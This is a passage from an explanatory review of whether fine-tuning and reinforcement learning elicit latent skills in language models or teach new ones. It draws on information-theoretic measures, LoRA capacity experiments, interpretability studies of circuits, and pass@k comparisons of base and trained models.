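*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when LoRA will do worse than updating all the weights. The predicted threshold for elicitation is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits absorbed per trained parameter. For teaching, it is more than about 1 bit per parameter. For an adapter with 40 million parameters, a common size for a 7-billion-parameter model, these thresholds are about 0.4 to 4 million bits for elicitation and over 40 million for teaching.

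A direct measurement of storage suggests that the two thresholds have different causes. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained exactly 704 bits and did not help predict any other, so they could count how much an adapter had stored. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were updated. Adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5, and these figures were still rising when training ended. The results agree fairly well with the estimate in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

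The threshold for teaching is close enough to this capacity that LoRA may well fall behind because it is running out of capacity. But the threshold for elicitation is at least 20 times lower, so limited capacity is an unlikely explanation there. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for both thresholds is still an open question.

The number of bits an adapter stores per parameter also depends on which layers it is attached to. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about the same size on different layers. Those on the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored 1.5 times as much as those on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapters stored more than four times as much. A threshold measured with one kind of adapter may therefore be wrong for another.

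Pretraining did not increase the amount an adapter could store. When training could adjust the overall scale of the output scores, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a network with random weights and 2.96 on a pretrained network. Tan and colleagues also cite Hazan and colleagues (2026), who froze random networks and trained LoRA adapters that recovered most of the accuracy of full training. A random network has no skills to elicit, so an adapter's success doesn't by itself show that a skill was latent.

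### Training only a handful of parameters

A much smaller number of trained parameters would be stronger evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) limited fine-tuning to a randomly chosen set of the model's parameters. Training only 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve across model sizes, model families and a range of tasks.

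At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold no more than 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. They could not hold much of a new skill, although they could hold the key to an unfamiliar notation. The first half of the gap may also be easier to close. If a base model scores badly because it answers in the wrong format, correcting the format could recover much of the gap without improving the underlying skill. The paper describes the number of trained parameters only as a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

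Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and capture its most important directions, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K from 76% to 91% with 13 such numbers, and to 95% with 120.

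Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used about 90,000 graded answers, but whatever the model retained from them had to fit into that space, which seems too small to hold a general method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

Part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers ran the test. In a comparison with a different set-up, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters brought it to 91.8%. Its gains were larger on harder problems, so the effect isn't limited to the format of answers to easy problems. Across six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, its average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from updating all the weights.

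Supervised fine-tuning of the same model did much worse with so few parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised training makes the model store irrelevant details of the example answers, whereas rewards depend only on whether an answer is correct. The base model had the same latent skill in both cases, so the number of parameters needed depends on the training method as well as on that skill.

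Qwen2.5 models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the difference is a sign of latent skill. But Morris and colleagues note that the difference could also come from the models' design. All their experiments were on mathematics, so nobody yet knows whether a few parameters would be enough for other skills.

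### What else changes the measurement

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues give an example in which one learner makes updates a tenth the size of another's. The smaller updates make the loss fall more slowly, which changes EDL even if both learners eventually reach the same loss. In the earlier illustration, smaller updates could keep the fast model's loss near 6 bits for several examples, and its EDL per example would then rise as if the skill were new. Researchers comparing two models therefore need to use the same procedure for both, and even then the procedure may suit one model better.

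Measurements on very small training sets are also noisy. With a single example, EDL is the loss on that example minus the final test loss, so an unusually easy or hard example can change it a lot. Elicitation often needs only a few examples, and the measure is least reliable on sets that small. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results vary between different samples or orderings of the data.

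EDL includes anything that helps with the test questions, whether a general method or a shortcut, so it doesn't show how a model improved. For example, it would include the gains O'Brien and colleagues' models made on multiple-choice questions after training on false documents.

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning, where the training data supplies the answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so Alice would have to send something else, such as the rewards. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, but that does not limit what the model stores to one bit.

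Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on three-digit addition, using the same adapter design and 2,000 training problems. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy or slightly more. The researchers estimated how much information each adapter had stored about its training answers by comparing its predictions on the training problems and on new ones. After adjusting for differences in difficulty, they estimated about 193 bits for supervised fine-tuning and 57 for reinforcement learning. The model got most of these sums right before training, so each reward reinforced a complete answer it had produced itself.

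The result was different for information that the model could not have known. The researchers hid random codes in the training answers for another task. For two-digit codes that appeared four times in the training set, three passes of supervised fine-tuning stored an average of 5.4 of each code's 6.6 bits in the adapter. Reinforcement learning stored none of the codes, because the model rarely or never guessed them and so received almost no rewards for doing so. How much a model absorbs therefore depends on whether the training method gives it the missing information.

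### A skill that is absent but quick to learn

The codes were certainly absent before training, yet supervised fine-tuning taught most of them quickly. EDL would not count them as generalisable information, because knowing one code doesn't help with another. A harder case for EDL is something the model lacked before training that helps with every later example.

The key to an invented set of digits is such a piece, and it holds just under 22 bits. Suppose an ideal learner can multiply perfectly and initially treats every possible key as equally likely. The learner lacks only the key, so the answers to any number of multiplications in the new symbols would take at most 22 bits to send in total. Its EDL could therefore never exceed 22 bits, and its EDL per example would fall after the first few examples. This pattern is the signature of elicitation, even though the key couldn't have been elicited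 because it didn't exist during pretraining.

A more precise measurement would not help either, because selecting one of 3.6 million behaviours that a model already has would take as many bits as selecting one of the 3.6 million possible keys. More generally, the rearranged formula contains only the test loss after each example, so any two models with the same learning curve have the same EDL, whatever they knew beforehand.

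A low EDL correctly reflects that the learner already had nearly everything it needed. This fits the finding in *Bits That Count* that the signatures depend on whether a model has relevant prior knowledge, which need not be the whole skill. On this interpretation, EDL estimates how much is missing. A high value under good training conditions is evidence that the model lacked many parts of the skill. A low value is evidence that it lacked only a few parts, or could work out the missing ones from a few examples, but it isn't evidence that the model had the whole skill.

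For misuse risk, the distinction between elicitation and teaching may not matter much if the missing information is easy to find. An attacker who has the key to a notation can supply 22 bits as easily as 3. But if the key is secret, no amount of general practice at multiplication will teach it to the model, whereas examples from a different area may be enough to elicit a skill the model already has.

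This difference suggests a further test, in which researchers fine-tune the model on problems whose digits, including those in the answers, use only five of the ten symbols, and then test it on problems that use the other five. If the symbols are Khmer numerals that the model already knows, the improvement should carry over. If the symbols are newly invented, there are still 120 ways to match the remaining five to the remaining digits, so the model would lack about 7 bits of the key, however long it trained on the first five.

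## What changes inside a model when it is fine-tuned?

EDL can't distinguish a skill that a model already had from one it learned easily. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, look for this difference by comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning. In most of the cases they have examined, fine-tuning reused much of what pretraining had built. This reuse is weaker evidence of elicitation than it sounds, because a model can also combine existing parts into a new skill.

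A model's internal activity is the set of numbers its layers compute. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity, such as a running count, from this activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it, so researchers also intervene. In pruning, they delete chosen neurons or weights and see how the model's behaviour changes. In patching, they copy one component's activity from one run into another, sometimes between two different models, and check whether the answer changes. In steering, they push the activity in a chosen direction, as Le and colleagues did to unlock hidden skills. Researchers can use these tools to look for a circuit, a set of components that can still do a task when the rest are disabled.

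### A wrapper over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built small models whose skills they controlled. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. They pretrained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter appears.

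In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained a model mostly to count a's, then fine-tuned it to count b's. They varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that involved counting b's, from 0.1% to 30%. They also gave some or all of the fine-tuning strings exactly one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the a's and adding one.

A model that had hardly practised counting b's took the shortcut and did badly on strings where the shortcut failed. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and ruined its performance on the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of a's from the middle layers. Jain and colleagues call this small addition a "wrapper" because it changes how the model uses the old skill but leaves the skill almost intact.

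They then trained the models to count a's again. Models that had practised b's often in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had hardly practised them took about 3,000. A comparison model that could initially count only b's took 4,500 steps and needed the larger of two learning rates. Pruning had given the best evidence of a wrapper in the models that had hardly practised b's, but those models regained the old skill only about a third sooner than the comparison model learned it.

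The contrast was greater in small models that write simple stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models not to include plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. Before retraining, one version included twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, that version included twists in 56% of its stories. The model pretrained without twists reached 31% after 30 steps and only 44% after 300. By 3,000 steps, both were between 75% and 81%.

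Fine-tuning changed the models more deeply only at the larger of the two learning rates, which were a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining rate. A compiled model that attended only to a's kept doing so unless the rate was the larger one and the shortcut was completely absent. A model that had hardly practised b's learned to count them properly only with the larger rate and data in which the shortcut sometimes failed. Probes stopped detecting the a's only when the rate was the larger one and the old skill was a poor fit for the new task. We should therefore expect wrappers when updates are small and an old skill is close enough to get the training answers right.

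Most of these experiments test whether an old skill survives fine-tuning, as did the experiments with password-locked models. They give less evidence about whether the new skill existed beforehand. A model that counts a's and adds one reuses nearly everything it had already learned, but it could not count b's before fine-tuning and still can't.

### The same circuit, used better

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines a skill that fine-tuning improved in an ordinary language model. The prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them. Guessing would score 14%. Llama-7B does this mainly with 72 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads find the right object's position in the prompt and pass that position on, and others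 use it to fetch the object's name.

The researchers then disabled all the other heads, in Llama-7B and in three fine-tuned versions of it.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the original 72 heads alone outperformed the full Llama-7B. The arithmetic data consisted of generated sums that didn't mention boxes, so it probably didn't teach the task directly.

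To locate the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues patched activity from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. However, this output depends on everything earlier in the network, so the heads themselves may not have improved. A new search of the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more with the same functions. The researchers suspect that the additional heads contribute to the improvement.

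Llama-7B already got 66% of the answers right, so it evidently had the skill before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues also note that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic tasks that the base models did badly on, and got a different result. When they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, the components in its circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that new circuits emerge. For problems with two steps, such as (61 − 45) × 45, they could approximate the circuit by combining the circuits for the separate steps. This suggests that the model already has the parts and needs to connect them.

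This is harder to interpret because the method keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so a slight change in a connection's strength can add it to the circuit or remove it. The researchers also found circuits that reproduced most of the base model's behaviour on these tasks even though its answers were mostly wrong. Finding a circuit for a task in a base model therefore doesn't prove that the model can do the task.

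### Knowing how to reason and knowing when

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do much better at mathematics than the base models they come from. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this improvement by steering the base models. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, four with supervised fine-tuning on solutions by DeepSeek's R1 (distillation), and one, QwQ-32B, with both.

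The researchers first grouped the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 types, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a direction that makes the base model write that kind of step. The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model ran alongside. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to decide which type of step should come next, and steered the base model towards it.

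The table shows scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

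Across three sets of problems, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and about 8% for the four distilled models. (The paper's figure of 11% matches its own results only if QwQ-32B is included.) For the reinforcement-learning models, the researchers steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. In two of these pairs, choosing the type of step at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20 and 28%, and steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

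Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models can already perform the steps, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use each one, whereas distillation teaches them new ways of reasoning. The conclusion about distillation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, their method may have failed to find the right directions in those models. The larger distilled models also did better, closing nearly 20% of the gap at 14 and 32 billion parameters and none at 1.5 and 8 billion, perhaps because larger base models can already perform more of the steps.

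The result for reinforcement learning is stronger, but it does not come from the base model alone. A model that has already learned when to check its work and when to try something else guides the base model throughout, and good timing may be much of what solving a hard problem requires. The directions may also contribute, because the researchers trained them to make the base model predict the reasoning model's own tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even five directions contain 7,680 trained numbers, and Morris and colleagues got large gains from training only 13. This result fits "parts present but not combined" best of the four cases in the opening section.

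In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that made its distilled version backtrack when they steered along it. Steering the base model along the same direction did not make it backtrack. Pretraining had produced the representation, but fine-tuning linked it to the behaviour, so distillation can also reuse representations that the base model already has.

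### Confidence that was already there

The evidence for a latent skill is more complete when researchers can show the skill in behaviour before fine-tuning and then trace it inside the model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence for Llama-3.1-8B's ability to judge its own answers. In one task, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with how it spreads its probability over the options when it simply answers. In the other, it chooses between answering a question and delegating it.

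Before any training on these tasks, the pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its actual uncertainty better than chance. Instruction tuning and LoRA fine-tuning improved the match, as did training on the delegation task, although the labels for that task specified only whether to answer or delegate. After training, the researchers could infer more about the model's uncertainty from its internal activity while it reported its confidence. Intervening on this activity changed the reports but had little effect on the accuracy of the answers. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning strengthened the link between an existing signal of uncertainty and the confidence the model reports. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from behavioural evidence, reporting that base models could already approximate the scores a separate judge would give their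 answers.

### How many weights change

Another possible sign of elicitation is that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, 86% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. In two tests, retraining only the weights that had changed under reinforcement learning produced almost the same model.

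The training data explains this difference better than the training method does. Training changes few weights if it reinforces what the model already tends to write. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers sampled from the model itself left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged.

Rounding also accounts for much of the apparent stability. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's value, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a check suited to this format and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged in a newer set of models. When they raised the learning rate, most of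 this sparsity disappeared. They also cite work in which it mostly disappeared under 32-bit storage, with no gain in performance. But rounding is not the full explanation, because the pretrained model also influences where the changes go. Five training runs from the same model, on different data, tended to change the same weights, with an overlap of about 0.58 in one layer, where chance would give about 0.43.

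We cannot tell whether a skill is new from the number of weights that changed. Changing 4% of a 7-billion-parameter model changes 280 million weights, seven times as many as in the typical LoRA adapter described earlier. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes had nearly full rank, so they were not simple in the way that LoRA's low-rank changes are. But even a tiny change can alter almost everything a model does, as a password lock shows.

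*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that when researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning also improved the model less, so the circuit may have changed less partly because the model learned less.

### Why reuse doesn't settle the question

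Small changes other than LoRA adapters can also give a random network a skill. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) shows that random networks can learn to carry out algorithms when only the layers that encode the input and output are trained. The paper interprets this to mean that some capabilities are available as soon as a network exists, but if that counts as having a skill, a network can have a latent skill without pretraining. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that the right soft prompt can make a completely random transformer predict by averaging over examples. The prompt supplies those examples, so it works much like Greenblatt and colleagues' French–English dictionary. Anyone who infers a latent skill from a small intervention should therefore try the same intervention on a random network.

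A fine-tuned model may also reuse part of an old skill without being able to perform the whole skill on new facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes transformers that learned to combine two facts, as in finding the capital of the country where someone was born. When fine-tuning introduced a new fact for the first step, the models could often combine it with an old one immediately. When the second step needed a new fact, they still completed the first step but could not finish without much more data or another long period of training. A researcher who examined only the first step would have found a working, reused component and might have concluded that the models had the whole skill.

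A model that has fully learned a related skill won't necessarily learn a new one quickly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) began with small networks that had all learned addition but computed it with different internal circuits. On a new operation, networks with a concentrated circuit took 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for those with a distributed circuit and 1,410 for a network trained from scratch. In another test, knowing addition slowed every network down. When the new task kept the old calculation and changed only the final step, such as adding 7 to each sum, the networks learned it 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than from scratch. How quickly a model learns a new task therefore depends on how it performs its existing skills as well as on which skills it has.

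### What would count as a new mechanism

To show that a model fine-tuned to multiply three-digit numbers has built a new mechanism for carrying digits, researchers would need to find components that compute the carry and show that disabling them ruins multiplication but not unrelated skills. They would also need to show that the base model does not compute the carry on the same problems, and that steering or patching its existing components cannot make it do so. Proving this absence is the hardest part, because the wrong probe can miss a mechanism that exists. It is much easier if the researchers controlled the pretraining or wrote the weights themselves.

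Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that distillation and supervised fine-tuning create many new attention heads for reasoning, while reinforcement learning creates few. They call a head "new" if it is part of the fine-tuned model's circuit but not the base model's, though every head already existed in the base model. They traced the two circuits on different text because each model begins its solutions differently.

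Their tests of what the heads do also gave inconsistent results. Disabling the new heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, but doing so in the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score from 40% to 53.3%. In another model, disabling about ten heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning often brought scores close to zero. But disabling heads involved in trivia questions also brought the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores close to zero, so such a drop doesn't show that the disabled heads are specialised for reasoning.

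Jain and colleagues' compiled models provide the clearest example of a new mechanism in these studies. A high learning rate and data without the shortcut changed which letters a model attended to. Jain and colleagues had written the original program, so they knew that fine-tuning had produced the new pattern. The model may still have kept its old mechanism for counting. In models pretrained on ordinary text, Wang, Hu and colleagues found rewired circuits, and steering failed to reconstruct distilled models. Both results suggest that fine-tuning created new mechanisms, but neither rules out that the base model already had them in some form.

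Fine-tuning can also add a new mechanism with little training. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a simple network that has learned all but one of the features a task requires. It proves that fine-tuning can add a neuron for the missing feature using a number of examples proportional to the size of the input, regardless of how many features the network already has. A network trained from scratch needs more examples as the number of features grows. Fine-tuning needs few examples in this case because pretraining supplied the other features, but the feature it adds is new.

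## Does reinforcement learning add skills or select among existing ones?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produces itself, so many researchers think it can only select among skills the model already has. Experiments on open models mostly support this for ordinary mathematics and programming, where training makes rare successes common but adds few new ones. Reinforcement learning can also get a model to combine skills in ways it almost never did before. Researchers disagree about whether these combinations are new skills, partly because they define "new skill" differently.

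### Why training needs some successes

Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the score

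Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the rewards then teach the model nothing about the problems it most needs to learn.

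If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. For p = 0.001, that is 1,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, so training would go through about 125 groups on average before this problem contributed anything. The same scarcity of successes explains why reinforcement learning could not unlock the password-locked models that imitated random tokens.

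The number of attempts needed to solve a problem rises steeply with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it needs about 11 attempts on average to solve a two-step problem and about 170,000 to solve a ten-step problem. If practice on short problems raises that probability to 0.7, the ten-step problem takes only about 35 attempts. A problem that is impractical to solve at the start of training may therefore become practical later, if what the model learns on easier problems carries over to harder ones.

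### What repeated attempts reveal

Researchers look for rare successes with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. For a single problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, this is 0.1% for one attempt, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

Researchers draw n samples for each problem and calculate what share of all possible sets of k samples contains at least one correct answer. They then average this share over the problems in a test. The model that scores higher when k is small can score lower when k is large. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but reduces the second to zero. With one attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5.5%. With 256 attempts, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 96%.

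### What reweighting allows

The opening section gave Li and Liu's formula for the ideal end point of reward training with a penalty of strength β for departing from the base model. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the base model's total probability of giving a correct answer, and p′ the probability after ideal training. Then

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Training multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The success rate would rise to 96% on a problem that the model had solved once in 1,000 attempts, but to only 0.02% on one that it had solved once in 100 million.

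Under this formula p′ is never lower than p, so ideal training would not reduce pass@k at any k. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model over many attempts, something the formula omits must be the cause. One possible cause is that all problems share the same weights, so learning to solve one can damage the model's answers to another. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes the decline to finite sampling, which can make the model settle on a wrong approach to a problem it sometimes got right.

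The formula is also of little use for finding the limits of training with a very weak penalty, or none. As β approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and the main obstacle becomes the 1/p attempts needed to find a first success.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning selects among existing skills in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained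 version when each had 128 attempts. With repeated sampling, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, with no penalty for departing from the base model, and tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
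|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. Much of the later training evidently fitted the model to the 2,000 training problems, which may be why it lost the ability to solve some others. Models trained with six different algorithms solved between 67.0 and 69.7% of new problems when given 256 attempts, and three of them slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. The evidence that this training enabled the model to solve few additional problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning necessarily leaves it unable to solve some it could solve before.

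Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions generated by its much larger R1 model did much better than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning was limited to what the base model could already produce.

Lucky guesses can inflate scores when a model gets many attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and would produce at least one correct answer for about 63% of the problems in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On the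 AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. These samples are small, but the programming results agree with them, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Benchmark contamination is harder to rule out. If a base model saw a test problem in pretraining, its one success in 1,000 attempts may be a partly memorised solution. Contamination would then make base models look more skilled than they are and overstate the evidence for selection. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. If pretraining covered similar problems so well that the base model can already solve most of them, reinforcement learning gives it little incentive to learn new skills, and averaging results over easy and hard problems can hide any skills it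 does learn.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

If reinforcement learning mainly changes which existing abilities a model uses, a few well-placed changes to the base model's output should recover much of the improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. The base model wrote solutions to 120 AIME problems while the trained model ran alongside. Wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's token. About 4% of tokens were inserted this way.

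| Version of Qwen3-4B | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using its own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt improvement from training. The word "Alright", which the trained model usually begins with, recovered 35% alone. The 35% is cleaner evidence of elicitation, because the word contains no mathematics and the base model wrote everything after it without help. But the figure is imprecise, since beginning with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

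The 90.5% is harder to interpret because the borrowed tokens could convey a good deal of the trained model's mathematical judgement. In the 38 successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, borrowing changed the text about 240 times per solution, and three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary wording. Using the base model's own most probable tokens at the same positions helped much less, and rules for inserting words such as "Wait" reduced accuracy sharply. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of a solution once the trained model has made certain choices for it. As in Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiment, the model making those choices has already been through the training.

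Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the improvement without the trained model. They sampled from the base model's probabilities raised to the fourth power, which makes its likely solutions even likelier. This raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5% on the easier problems of MATH-500, where the trained model reached 84.4%, and gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. So reinforcement learning does more than make the base model's likely solutions likelier. It could still be selecting among existing skills, because it rewards correct answers, whereas raising probabilities to a power favours common answers, including common mistakes.

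With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The trained model's lead had disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but its choices still helped a model that kept more variety in its answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result does not prove that training created solutions the base model could not produce.

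### Longer training

A few hundred steps may be too few for a model to discover much. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, especially outside the areas that pretraining covered well. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They used several measures to keep the model exploring, and periodically replaced the reference model in the penalty with the current one. Each replacement gives training a new starting point, so the odds of success can multiply again. After three full rounds at β = 0.1, the odds would ideally have grown by a factor of 22,000 cubed, or about ten trillion.

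Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the resulting models with up to thousands of attempts per question. Several members of the ProRL team were among their co-authors. They sorted 3,404 questions by which model had solved them at least once, comparing the second version of ProRL with the distilled model it came from:

- Both solved 2,388.
- Only the ProRL model solved 48.
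- Only the distilled model solved 175.
- Neither solved 793.

After training, the model solved about 6% of the questions that the distilled model had missed, but it failed on nearly four times as many that the distilled model had solved. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts will sometimes not solve it at all in another set of attempts.

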